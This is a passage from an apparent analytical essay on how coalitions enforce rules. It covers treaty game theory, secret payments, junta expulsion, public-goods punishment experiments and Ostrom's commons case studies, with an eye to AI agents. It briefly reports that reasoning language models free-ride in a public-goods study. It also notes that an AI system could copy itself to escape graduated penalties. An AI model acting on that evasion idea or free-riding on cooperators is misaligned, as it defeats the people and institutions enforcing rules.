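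The result is a problem for agents who care mainly about the very long-run future, because they are about as patient as agents can be. They would be unusually reliable parties to a treaty, but they would also be more stubborn than most about its wording. Agents that refuse to deceive can't exaggerate what they would need in order to sign, though they can decline to reveal it. If others can verify their honesty, they can reveal what they need and be believed, which removes one common cause of delay.

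### Secret payments

Punishment can also fail when several agents break the rules together. *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2020) studies groups that interact repeatedly and can deviate jointly, but cannot commit to a course of action for more than one period. If everyone can see every action and payment, the threat of joint deviation makes no difference, and patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

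Suppose three members of a treaty get 4 a year each, and two of them, A and B, could get 10 between them by breaking it together, whatever the third did. A threat against A alone can deter them. If A joins a breach, B and the third member will treat A badly from then on, in a way that suits B well enough. A therefore refuses to join. B would like to compensate A for the expected loss, but an open payment would itself be grounds for punishment.

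If B can pay A secretly, the deterrent fails. Because the two can always divide their joint gain so that both benefit, no treaty that gives them less than 10 in total will last. The third member's share therefore falls from 4 to no more than 2. Ali and Liu prove that when payments are secret, every coalition gets at least the lowest total that everyone else could force on it by acting against it. Greater patience does not lower this minimum, but better sanctions might, because it depends on how much harm the others can do.

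The obvious danger for an enforcement coalition is that a violator will secretly pay inspectors or punishers to do nothing. Ali and Liu also consider games in which some players can veto any decision. The veto holders can be made to share generously if payments are visible, but they end up with everything if they can make secret payments. A coalition that cannot act without two or three powerful members might have the same problem. Only groups whose members can pay one another in secret get the guaranteed minimum, so a coalition could gain a lot by keeping its most powerful members' finances open to inspection, even if it can't watch everyone.

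### Allies who may turn on one another

In treaty models, a member can leave, but its partners never expel it and divide what it owned, as members of a junta might. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote the economist Gordon Tullock's claim that a junta tends to shrink, one exclusion after another, until a single man is left. Their 2008 paper *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* explains why the shrinking may stop sooner. In the paper's model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest and share the spoils in proportion to its members' power. No agent can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally afterwards.

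Suppose three agents have powers 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half the total power can expel the rest. Any two agents can expel the third, since even the weakest pair has 7 out of 12. But once only two are left, the stronger can expel the weaker. The agent with 3 therefore refuses to join either of the others in a plot, and the agent with 4 refuses to join the agent with 5. All three stay because distrust between any two of them protects the third.

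If a fourth agent with power 10 arrives, the first three can safely combine to expel it, because they have 12 of the 22 units of power and already know that they are stable as a trio. Being the strongest is a disadvantage here. The newcomer can't break up the trio by recruiting one or two of its members, because it would have more than half the power in any such alliance and could expel its partners next.

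A rule meant to protect agents from expulsion can have the opposite effect. Suppose that an expulsion requires more than two thirds of all power. The agents with 4 and 5 can then expel the agent with 3, because together they have three quarters of the total. Afterwards the agent with 5 has only 56 per cent of the remaining power, too little to expel the agent with 4. The higher threshold therefore makes it safe for the two stronger agents to ally against the weakest.

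Side constraints could have a similar effect, which may favour the agents that hold them. Suppose the agent with 5 is a violator, and the agent with 4 has a constraint against attacking anyone who has done nothing wrong. If the agent with 3 can verify that constraint, it can help expel the violator without fear of being next. Two opportunists with the same powers could not trust each other enough to try. A constraint that slows an agent's growth can therefore help it gain allies, provided that others can tell the constraint is real. If they can't, the violator is as safe as in the original example.

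A coalition may also need support from agents on neither side, and its rivals can compete for that support. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) models two great powers that use payments and economic threats to win over third countries, and estimates the effects from Cold War data. Both tools brought countries into alignment but were expensive. In such a competition, constrained agents would have fewer permissible threats than their rivals and would probably have to rely more on payments.

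### Members who keep the rule on principle

Some agents comply because they value compliance itself, but this does not necessarily make treaties much easier to form. Barrett assumed, in the five-country game, that every signatory keeps its word even when it would gain by breaking it, and still only two countries sign. The assumption prevents members from cheating, but it doesn't make outsiders join, since they break no promise by staying out.

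Full cooperation becomes possible if the signatories are equally bound to carry out punishments that hurt themselves. They could agree that if any of the five stays out, the other four will stop cooperating altogether. An outsider would then get 0 instead of 12, so all five would sign and earn 11 each. If one stayed out anyway, the four punishers would give up 8 each, which would tempt ordinary states to relent but not agents that can verifiably commit themselves.

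The closest equivalent threat a moral coalition could make is to close its enforcement fund, but that would free violators to harm everyone, including the members who paid. Withholding the fund's protection from the agent that refused would be safer. That works for defence against attack, which the coalition can provide selectively, but much less well for a general climate of honesty, which benefits everyone.

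The ability to commit can also make matters worse. In Barrett's game, if the countries decide one after another, the first three announce that they are staying out, and the last two have to sign because otherwise there would be no agreement. An agent that can bind itself verifiably can bind itself not to contribute, and it has reason to do so before the others do. A constraint against lying, slavery or aggression does not forbid refusing to contribute. The members would also need to value doing their share of enforcement, and many people who would never own a slave feel no obligation to help enforce a ban on slavery.

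Commitment works better when combined with payments to new members. In a 1993 article reprinted in *Coalitions and Networks*, a collection from the Italian research foundation FEEM, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco show that a small coalition can use its gains to pay others to join, in some cases until every country is inside. In the five-country game, the two founding signatories could pay each of the other three countries 1 to make up for what it loses by joining. Each founder would end up with 9.5 instead of 2. But a founder that then left would get 12, so the plan collapses unless the founders are bound to stay. Agents that keep their promises on principle could carry out such a plan in cases where ordinary states could not.

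They would still have to agree on who the founders are, because the founders pay the recruits, and on what the rule forbids. One member may count a misleading silence as deception while another counts only false statements, and each has reason to hold out for its own definition, as in the first phase of Fearon's model. Moral conviction could prolong the dispute, since a member that thinks the looser definition permits real wrongs will not trade away the stricter one for concessions on other terms.

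## Experiments on punishment with people and with language models

Models of treaties and joint punishment have to assume either that coalition members will give up some of their own payoff to punish violators or that they won't. Experimenters can put people in that position and see what they do. Most use the public-goods game, which is also the basis of many of the evolutionary models.

### One round of the public-goods game

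*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) uses a typical version of the public goods game. Four anonymous players get 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put in nothing. Each contributed token therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor.

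If all four players put in everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. If three put in everything and the fourth keeps her tokens, the project pays 24 to each player, so the three contributors finish with 24 and the free-rider finishes with 44, which is 12 more than if she had contributed.

Punishment adds a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can each assign up to 10 deduction points to anyone in the group. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Suppose each of the three contributors spends 2 tokens on punishing the free-rider. She loses 18 tokens and finishes with 26, which is 6 less than if she had contributed. The punishers finish with 22 each. If one of them declines to punish, he is a second-order free-rider and keeps 24 tokens. The original free-rider then loses only 12, exactly what she gained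 by not contributing, so she finishes no worse off than if she had contributed.

Even when all three punish, the free-rider finishes 4 tokens ahead of them. That wouldn't deter someone who cared mainly about being ahead. Each punisher would have to spend 3 tokens to bring her below them, which would leave her with 17 and them with 21.

The experimenters chose the three-to-one ratio, which corresponds to e = 3, the most favourable case in the earlier table of coalition spending. The ratio may be less favourable outside the laboratory.

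### Higher contributions, but often lower earnings

In public goods experiments, contributions usually dwindle over repeated rounds when players can't punish each other. Given the chance, many players punish at a loss to themselves. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free-riders heavily even when they gain nothing material from it, and that the further someone falls below the group's standard, the more punishment they receive. In a later experiment, published in 2002, they found further support for this and traced the punishment to negative emotions towards free-riders.

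These results make second-order free riding look like a less hopeless problem than it is in theory, at least among people. It is less clear whether they apply to other agents. A finance ministry deciding whether to fund sanctions may have no feelings comparable to those of the people in the experiments, and the same might be true of an AI system.

Talking is another possible remedy. *Covenants with and without a Sword: Self-Governance Is Possible*, by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992), studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, where what one user takes is gone for the others and it is hard to keep anyone out. In one arrangement, players could talk, either once or repeatedly, but couldn't punish one another. In a second, they could punish repeatedly but not talk. In a third, they talked once and could then punish. The paper rejects an assumption political theorists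 often make, that people can't make credible promises under strong temptation unless an outside authority enforces them.

Punishment can still leave a group poorer. Engelmann and Nikiforakis list the Ostrom study and both Fehr and Gächter studies among those in which groups often earned less when players could punish. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found only one in which punishment had raised average earnings. In the others, the punishers' spending and the targets' losses offset the group's gains from higher contributions.

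Earnings may recover if the game goes on long enough. Most punishment happens early, and groups need less of it once people contribute reliably. In an experiment with fixed groups and 50 rounds, which Engelmann and Nikiforakis also describe, punishment raised both contributions and earnings.

But players in these games normally receive the same endowment every round, however much they lost in the previous one. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that real punishment can reduce the resources people have the next day. They imagine a band of hunters who punish a slacker, which leaves both the slacker and the punishers with less energy for the next hunt, so they catch less, eat less and grow weaker. Since punishment is heaviest at the start, these losses could cancel the gains from a longer game. This objection is serious for agents competing over growth, because an early loss compounds.

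Rewards avoid some of this waste. In repeated public-goods games where players could recognise one another from round to round, rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did and led to higher earnings. When both were available, rewards raised contributions and earnings, while punishment left contributions unchanged and lowered earnings. An enforcement coalition could presumably reward compliance without breaking any of its own constraints. But rewarding a power maximiser for restraint also gives it resources it can use to expand.

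People have also played a version of the prepaid punishment fund. As in the theory, the fund became established only when players who contributed to the common project but not to the fund were also punished. A coalition that wants a standing enforcement budget may therefore need to penalise missed payments from the beginning. Peer punishment was more stable than the experimenters had expected, so a coalition might manage for some time by relying on members who are willing to punish violators directly.

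### Groups that compete for members

Unlike these experiments, a 2006 study by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach pitted a group that could punish against one that couldn't. It is the closest laboratory test of whether enforcing groups outcompete others. The 84 participants played in seven sets of 12, for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between two groups. In the sanction-free group, players contributed to a project and could do nothing about those who didn't. In the sanctioning group, they could also spend tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one. Each group's project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among that group's members.

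Everyone received 20 tokens for the project and another 20 afterwards, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on punishments and rewards. Each member would earn 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and no one was punished, and 40 if no one contributed.

Only 37 per cent of players chose the sanctioning group in the first round, and they earned less than the rest (39.2 tokens against 44.3). By the last round, 93 per cent were in it. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum, while players in the sanction-free group earned 41.9. Gürerk and colleagues described the sanction-free group as "fully depopulated", which slightly overstates the result, since six of the 84 players were still in it.

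The original experiment had only seven sets of players in one laboratory, but its result has held up well. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European countries. They set the criteria for success in advance. By the last round, most players in significantly more than half of the sets, and at least 75 per cent of players overall, had to be choosing the sanctioning group. That group also had to have significantly higher contributions and earnings.

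| Laboratory | First-round earnings, with and without sanctions | Last-round share choosing sanctions | Last-round earnings, with and without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 39.2 / 44.3 | 93% | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Zurich | 33.9 / 43.9 | 97% | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 35.3 / 44.0 | 92% | 49.1 / 41.3 |
| Valencia | 34.7 / 43.5 | 92% | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 36.3 / 44.6 | 88% | 50.6 / 42.0 |
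| Bologna | 35.8 / 43.9 | 81% | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Warsaw | 33.1 / 44.2 | 83% | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Oxford | 33.1 / 43.6 | 64% | 42.6 / 41.3 |

Five laboratories met every criterion. In Warsaw and Oxford the sanctioning group's higher earnings were not statistically significant, and in Oxford too few players joined it. Valencia passed, although members of its sanctioning group contributed only about half their tokens and took more than ten rounds to move ahead. In most places it was enough for between 16 and 30 per cent of high contributors to punish low contributors.

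The sanctioning group won by attracting members rather than by growing faster than a rival or conquering it. In a commentary on the experiment, Henrich (2006) describes two ways cooperative behaviour can spread between groups: people copy successful individuals elsewhere, or they move to where those individuals live. Both depend on people being willing to switch. Players who moved to the sanctioning group began to live by its rules, and each move shrank the other group. Two states or two AI systems with fixed and opposed values would not merge in this way just because one was doing better.

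Early rounds would matter much more in a contest over growth than they did in the original experiment. Before round 5, members of the sanctioning group earned about 14 per cent less than the others. This did them no lasting harm, because nobody could use higher earnings to attack and everyone got a fresh endowment each round. An enforcement coalition that fell behind early in the same way might be weakest when its rivals had the most reason to destroy it.

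Players who stayed in the sanction-free group also could not exploit the other group. They could free-ride only on each other, and as contributors left, they had less and less to take. Constrained agents, however, worry about violators who deceive or attack outsiders. If a player in the sanction-free group could have taken 10 tokens a round from the sanctioning group, he would have earned about 52 at the end, slightly more than its members, and would have had no reason to move.

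The experiment is good evidence that a group which disciplines its own members can attract volunteers. It provides little evidence about restraining outsiders, since the sanctioning group had no power over anyone who stayed out. It also doesn't show that punishment alone would have won, because members could reward as well as punish. Lo Iacono and colleagues call the original experiment's exact settings rather arbitrary, and ask how expensive sanctions could become before the sanctioning group lost its advantage.

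### Punishment of cooperators

Antisocial punishment, which undid cooperation in some of the models, also occurs among people. Herrmann and his co-authors had 1,120 university students in 16 cities play the four-person game described above for ten rounds, with and without punishment. In some cities, students punished almost only free-riders. In others, they punished players who had given as much as they had, or more, about as harshly as those who had given less.

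The effect on cooperation was large, as average contributions out of 20 tokens show for seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions. Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase, so researchers had been generalizing from the places where punishment works best.

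The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its players contributed (the rank correlation was −0.90). Among groups that started at the same level, each extra point of punishment of free-riders went with about half a token more in later contributions, while each extra point of punishment of cooperators went with 2.2 tokens less (about 1.3 after allowing for differences between cities). These are correlations, and low cooperation might itself provoke some of the antisocial punishment, but they suggest that a little antisocial punishment can cancel the benefit of much more punishment of free-riders.

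Revenge is probably the main motive for antisocial punishment. Players who were punished in one round gave out more antisocial punishment in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but could guess that it was a high contributor. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people punish high contributors for making them look bad. An agent that keeps a demanding moral rule might well be resented for the same reason, even if it never punished anybody.

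Antisocial punishment was harsher where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal punishment supplements good legal institutions but can't replace them. If so, joint punishment may work worst between hostile powers, where no trusted court exists and each side sees the other's penalties as aggression. The experiments are weak evidence about hostile powers, though, because the subjects were students in a computer room, all playing under the same rules.

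The replication of the two-group experiment used only European laboratories, none of them in the cities with the most antisocial punishment. But Lo Iacono and colleagues cite a similar experiment in Turkey that supported the original result. Perhaps people punish more constructively in a group they have chosen to join.

### When players can answer defection with defection

In a group game, a contributor who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts everyone else. Dreber and colleagues had people play in pairs, so that each player could respond to one person without affecting others. Their 104 participants, from colleges around Boston, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. In one version, a player who cooperated paid 1 and the other player received 3, while a player who defected gained 1 and the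 other lost 1. A player could also punish by paying 1 to make the other lose 4. Each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another.

The option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 43 to 60 per cent in this version, and from 21 to 52 per cent in a version where cooperation was worth less. Average earnings did not change significantly in either. The highest earners tended to answer defection with defection, while the lowest earners punished most often. Punishment sometimes set off counter-punishment that ruined both sides, and a few players punished without provocation.

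Dreber and colleagues conclude that punishment is a losing strategy in games of cooperation and may have evolved for coercion and dominance instead. This is less discouraging for an enforcement coalition than it sounds, because the coalition exists to coerce violators.

A constrained agent also faces a different choice than Dreber's winners did, because it can't defect if it may not take from others. These are the payoffs against an opponent who defects, in the version where cooperation gives the other player 3.

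| Response to a defector | Own payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −2 | 4 |
| Punish | −2 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 |

Winners respond to defection by defecting in return, which the constraint forbids. Of the two remaining responses, punishing is no worse for the agent in that round than cooperating, and it leaves the defector 7 units worse off than cooperating would. The finding that winners don't punish therefore gives a constrained agent no reason to tolerate defection. It does suggest that the agent will earn less than a rival who is free to defect in return, which is another instance of the competitive handicap. However, the game does not include the option of withdrawing trade.

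The stakes were small compared with those of going to war over a principle. Participants received an average of $26, including $15 for showing up, and a player who lost every round went home with only a little less money.

### Protections that exist only in the laboratory

In both the original two-group experiment and its replication, every player began with 1,000 tokens in reserve, so hardly anyone could go bankrupt. This is sensible experimental design, but it meant that no player could ruin the punishers, which is what a real enforcement coalition has most reason to fear. Players also could not seize the punishers' tokens or expel them from the game, and punishing was no cheaper for rich players than for poor ones.

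The computer also reported every contribution accurately and collected every fine, so players never had to look for hidden violations, argue about whether one had occurred, or make an unwilling offender pay. States have to solve these problems through verification and military power.

In the usual experiment, everyone who can punish can also be punished. High contributors may be following the rule partly out of fear, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how they would act if they were immune, as a dominant enforcer would be. Experimenters have begun to give some players permanent immunity, which is a more relevant test of a dominant enforcer than a game among equals.

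Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but doubts that it explains much cooperation elsewhere. He reads the ethnographic and historical evidence as showing that institutions that arise on their own usually discipline people in ways that put little burden on the punishers, and rely on people's expectation of dealing with each other again. Laboratory players may punish at their own expense partly because the experimenter has given them few other ways to respond.

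### Language models in the same games

Researchers have started putting language models into similar situations. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, the models managed a shared resource. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (June 2025) is closer to the two-group experiment, since its models played a public-goods game and could choose a sanctioning institution. Its main finding is that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, become free-riders.

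This isn't very surprising if the models are trying to maximise their own payoff. In the four-player game, a player who puts a token in the project gets back only 0.4 of a token, so keeping it is more profitable. Many people contribute anyway, even though they can work this out. A coalition of AI agents may therefore be unable to rely on its members to punish at a loss, as people do, unless developers train them to do so or make punishment profitable.

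The finding comes from models that newer systems have overtaken, and it does not show that free-riding is a fixed trait of AI systems that reason. Their behaviour could depend on their training, their instructions, and whether they recognise a well-known experiment. The tokens in such a game are also of no later use to a language model, so its choices are weak evidence about how an agent would act if it could keep its winnings and use them to grow.

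## Field studies of shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation

Some farming and fishing communities have enforced rules for centuries, and a few have left written records of whom they fined and for what. Their members have more at stake than players in a laboratory, who risk a few dollars and then go home. A farmer who gets no water in a dry summer can lose a season's crop, and he has to go on living beside the people he accuses of stealing the water.

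When Elinor Ostrom began collecting such cases in the 1980s, many scholars assumed that people sharing a resource would ruin it unless a government took control or someone divided it into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she tested that assumption by comparing groups that had written and enforced their own rules with groups that had failed.

Ostrom and her colleagues drew on a bibliography of nearly 5,000 case studies. They kept those that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. Ostrom then limited the book to renewable resources within one country, each used by between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on it. She said that the cases were not a random sample, and compared her method to that of biologists who study a process in whichever organism shows it most clearly.

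She also left out situations in which users could do major harm to people outside the group. That is a reasonable way to isolate the problem of self-government, but an enforcement coalition exists largely because some agents harm outsiders.

### Taking turns in Alanya and Valencia

The Turkish port of Alanya had about 100 fishers, many working in boats with a crew of two or three. In the early 1970s they fought over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years experimenting with ways to share the spots. Under the system they settled on, the fishers listed all usable sites each September, spaced so that one net would not block the fish from the next. Every licensed fisher then drew lots for a starting site. He moved one site east each day until January and one site west each day after that, so everyone had the same chance at the migrating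 fish.

The fishers did their own monitoring. A man whose turn had come at one of the best sites was sure to be there early, so anyone fishing it out of turn would meet the person with the most to lose. The rightful user was prepared to defend his place by force, and the others supported him because they wanted their own turns respected. A cheat risked a fight and a wasted morning. Violations were rare, and the fishers settled them at the local coffeehouse.

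The state had some role. Each year the fishers gave a copy of the list to the mayor and the local gendarme, and national law gave cooperatives some authority over local arrangements. Ostrom nonetheless rated the system fragile, because it didn't limit the number of fishers and they had no regular forum for changing the rules.

For at least 550 years, farmers around Valencia, Spain, have met to make and revise irrigation rules. When water is low, which is most of the time, the farmers along a channel irrigate in a fixed order. Each takes as much as he needs, provided he doesn't waste it, and anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. The next farmer in line is therefore usually nearby and watching. Paid ditch-riders patrol the canals, supervised by a syndic. The farmers on the canal elect the syndic from among themselves, and he can lose his job if he allocates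 water unfairly.

Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a court made up of the syndics of seven canals. It meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, without lawyers. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part, and the others decide on the spot, applying that canal's rules on fines and damages.

Surviving books of fines from Castellón, a district with very similar arrangements, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 200 each year were for taking water illegally or trying to. Ostrom estimates that the district's 1,000 or so irrigators had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, so the recorded offences amount to 0.8 per cent of opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would be only about 3 per cent.

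The fines were a few pennies at most. In a drought, stolen water could save a whole crop, so farmers would have gained by stealing even if the guards had caught them every time. By the deterrence condition used earlier, the fines should not have worked, so the farmers must have had other reasons to wait their turn. A farmer caught stealing was humiliated in front of people he would deal with for the rest of his life, and farmers could see that most of their neighbours were waiting their turn.

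### A village that could not keep newcomers out

Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, had rules as ingenious as Alanya's. Crews fished from the beach with nets half a mile long. Only two nets fitted on the beach at once, and 20 or 30 in total would have been enough to make full use of it. A rotation gave every net its turn at the better side of the harbour and the better time of day. Paul Alexander, who spent two years in the village, never saw a dispute about the order of turns, although three men were murdered there during his fieldwork.

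The villagers failed to limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets, one share brought in 1/160 of the catch. Two sons who inherited a share jointly would get 1/320 each. But if one of them helped build a new net instead, each son would get 1/168, and everyone else would get slightly less.

A 1933 law capped the number of nets at the 32 then registered, but officials didn't enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. After a petition in 1946, a government agent agreed to cap the number at 77, which slowed the growth for a while. In 1964 an entrepreneur named David Mahattea, who had found it hard to buy shares in existing nets, asked his member of parliament for permission to build more. The revenue officer refused at first but later agreed. A rival faction leader got the same favour from the opposition party's candidate, who won the next election. Together, Mahattea and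 his rival added 24 nets.

The other fishers twice shut out the new nets by restarting the rotation before those nets had their turn. After the second time, the owners of the new nets warned that they would resist any further attempt. In 1966 the two sides launched nets at the same time and fought at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971 the average net was in use only seven times a year.

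Mawelle's fishers could discipline one another but could not exclude anyone, and the newcomers won because the state used force on their side. A coalition that relies on a stronger power to back its rules faces the same danger, since violators can lobby that power too.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom compared Mawelle and other failures with communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines whose arrangements had lasted between 100 and 1,000 years. The successful groups had very different rules, but she found eight features the rules shared, which she called design principles. She described the list as speculative.

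1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
2. Rules about what users may take and must contribute fit local conditions.
3. Most people bound by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties are graduated, depending on how serious the offence is and on its circumstances.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby.
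7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, users organise these tasks in several nested layers.

The principles on boundaries, monitoring, penalties and nesting relate most directly to enforcement. Boundaries ensure that the people who restrain themselves get the benefit. In 1483 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that an outsider who bought land there gained no right to the common pasture. A later rule forbade anyone, including villagers, to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Boundaries also make expulsion possible, and some Japanese villages used banishment as a last resort.

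The successful groups avoided second-order free riding by making monitoring easy or even profitable. In Alanya and Valencia, people watched one another while waiting for their own turn. The Törbel official who enforced the limit on cows kept half the fines, and in Castellón a third of each fine went to the accuser. The young men who patrolled Japanese village forests demanded cash and sake from offenders and kept both. Monitors also learned whether their neighbours were complying, which helped them judge whether it still made sense to comply themselves. These cases fit Guala's argument that real communities discipline people in ways that put little burden on the punishers. A coalition could likewise give whoever exposes a violation a share of the penalty.

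Ostrom thinks graduated penalties work because most users are willing to obey as long as nearly everyone else does. An offender who receives a small fine learns that the monitors are paying attention and will probably catch others too, which makes obeying seem less foolish. A heavy fine on a normally honest person in trouble may only make him resentful. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a patrolman once found thirty people, including heads of leading families, cutting poles in the forest before the official opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school. Repeat offenders elsewhere could lose their tools and horses, and eventually their place in the village.

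A light first penalty works on people who share the aim of the rule, but it encourages calculating violators. Suppose a fraud earns 5 and the fine for a first offence is 1. A firm that sets up ten subsidiaries, each closing after one fraud, makes a profit of 40. An AI system that could copy itself might do the same thing more cheaply. After some violations, such as a successful surprise attack, there may be nobody left to punish a second offence.

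The commitment Ostrom describes is also weaker than a side constraint, because her villagers promise to obey if the others do and make an exception for dire emergencies. Agents bound by a side constraint can make their contributions to enforcement depend on what others do, but not their obedience. Her account may therefore be a better description of how coalition members would share the burden of enforcement than of why they keep the constraint.

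Nested organizations divide the work of governing by scale. The farmers on each of Valencia's seven canals run their own canal. After the Thursday court, their syndics can hold a second meeting to decide matters that affect all seven, such as when to start low-water procedures.

### How well the principles have held up

Ostrom scored her cases against her design principles. The long-lasting cases were bound to score well because she had derived the principles from them, so the other cases are a better test. These include Port Lameron, a Canadian harbour whose fishers guard their own grounds without federal recognition.

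| Case | Clear boundaries | Monitoring | Right to organise | Ostrom's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia, irrigation | yes | yes | yes | robust |
| Port Lameron, fishery | yes | yes | no | fragile |
| Alanya, fishery | no | yes | weak | fragile |
| Mawelle, fishery | no | yes | no | failure |
| Kirindi Oya (Sri Lanka), irrigation | yes | no | no | failure |
| Mojave (California), groundwater | no | no | yes | failure |

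The Mawelle fishery and the Kirindi Oya irrigation project both failed, even though the first had good monitoring and the second had clear boundaries. But there are too few cases to tell how much any one principle contributes.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and coded 77 separate cases in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They counted a case as supporting a principle if the principle was present and the community had succeeded, or if it was absent and the community had failed. Supporting cases outnumbered the others by at least two to one for every principle. The association was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for every principle except nesting, which reached only the 10 per cent level. The weaker result for nesting matters for scaling the principles up, although it may partly reflect how many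 cases reported on nesting.

Cox and colleagues found at least as much support for Ostrom's principles in the 31 studies that never mentioned them as in the other 60. This suggests that the support doesn't merely reflect researchers finding what they were looking for. The main criticisms came from abstract papers without systematic data.

These are still correlations, and a village whose members already trust each other may find it easier both to organise patrols and to protect its forest. The coding also can't show that penalties work better when they start small, because a village with no penalties and a village with only harsh ones would both count as lacking graduated sanctions.

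Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld partly separated the effects of people's dispositions from those of their rules in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010). They had members of 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia play a cooperation game, and compared the results with the state of each group's forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do, managed their forests better, and monitoring was one of the main ways these people enforced cooperation. This supports Ostrom's view that small penalties depend on a population mostly willing to comply. It also suggests that copying a successful group's rules may achieve little where conditional cooperators are scarce.

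The larger problem is that researchers mostly study commons that survived. Ostrom chose some of her cases because they had lasted. Suppose 90 per cent of all villages fine first offenders lightly, whether or not their commons survive. Then 90 per cent of the survivors will have light fines, even if the fines make no difference. Comparing survivors with failures corrects for this only if the known failures resemble the unknown ones. A commons that collapsed long before any researcher arrived may have left no trace, especially if a stronger neighbour seized the land and drove the users away. An enforcement coalition would most need to learn from those failures.

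### From villages to the whole world

*The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) treats catching fish and emitting greenhouse gases as the same kind of dilemma. A user who holds back while the neighbours don't gives up the short-term benefit, and the resource collapses anyway. If villages can escape this dilemma, perhaps larger groups can too. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists strong multilateral coordination as one of three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future, and a worldwide version of Alanya would be an example of it.

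In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), Thomas Dietz, Elinor Ostrom and Paul Stern proposed layered institutions of several kinds, with some deliberate redundancy, for problems that no village can handle alone. Layering is attractive because it keeps each group small. If every group had 50 members and sent a delegate to a group at the next level, six levels would cover everyone on Earth, and nobody would have to monitor more than 49 others.

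Groundwater disputes in California offer some support for building upwards in this way. Near Los Angeles, water users who were draining their groundwater negotiated limits one basin at a time, and the agreements have held for decades. In the Mojave region, which has many basins, a single agency went to court in 1966 to settle water rights for the whole area at once. The users couldn't agree on whether it was one basin or several, and the agency suspended the case in 1974. A coalition that begins with one worldwide definition of deception might stall in the same way.

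The highest layer of Ostrom's nested systems always sits inside a state, but the six-level scheme has nothing above its top group of 50 blocs, each with about 160 million people. If one of those blocs is a well-armed violator, the other 49 have no equivalent of a water court to take it to. They again have to rely on joint punishment or a treaty, with fewer parties but the same incentives.

How much the state contributed is debatable. Ostrom points out that no outside authority took part in daily enforcement in her long-lasting cases, and governments have often done harm. When Nepal nationalised its village forests, villagers who had restrained their use began to overuse them. But irrigators in modern Valencia can manage with tiny fines partly because the state keeps their neighbours from hiring soldiers and seizing the canal.

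The other conditions are also hard to reproduce. The users in Ostrom's successful cases lived side by side, expected their grandchildren to do the same, and did not differ greatly in wealth or skills. They could also keep strangers out, whereas a coalition that must bind everyone can withhold trade or protection from those it expels but cannot remove them from the world, and they may keep growing.

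Violators' faster growth also limits how long a coalition can spend learning. Alanya's fishers needed more than ten years of trial and error. At the growth rates used earlier, violators' resources would grow about 10 per cent relative to the coalition's in a decade, which a large coalition could withstand. Over the 550 years in which Valencia's irrigators have been able to refine their rules, violators' resources would grow more than two-hundredfold relative to the coalition's.

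## The record of arms control

Governments that sign an arms treaty have no court above them, so they have to rely on one another to notice violations and respond to them. Treaties differ widely in how well they provide for either.

| Treaty | In force | How members check on each other | Best-known breach or exit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
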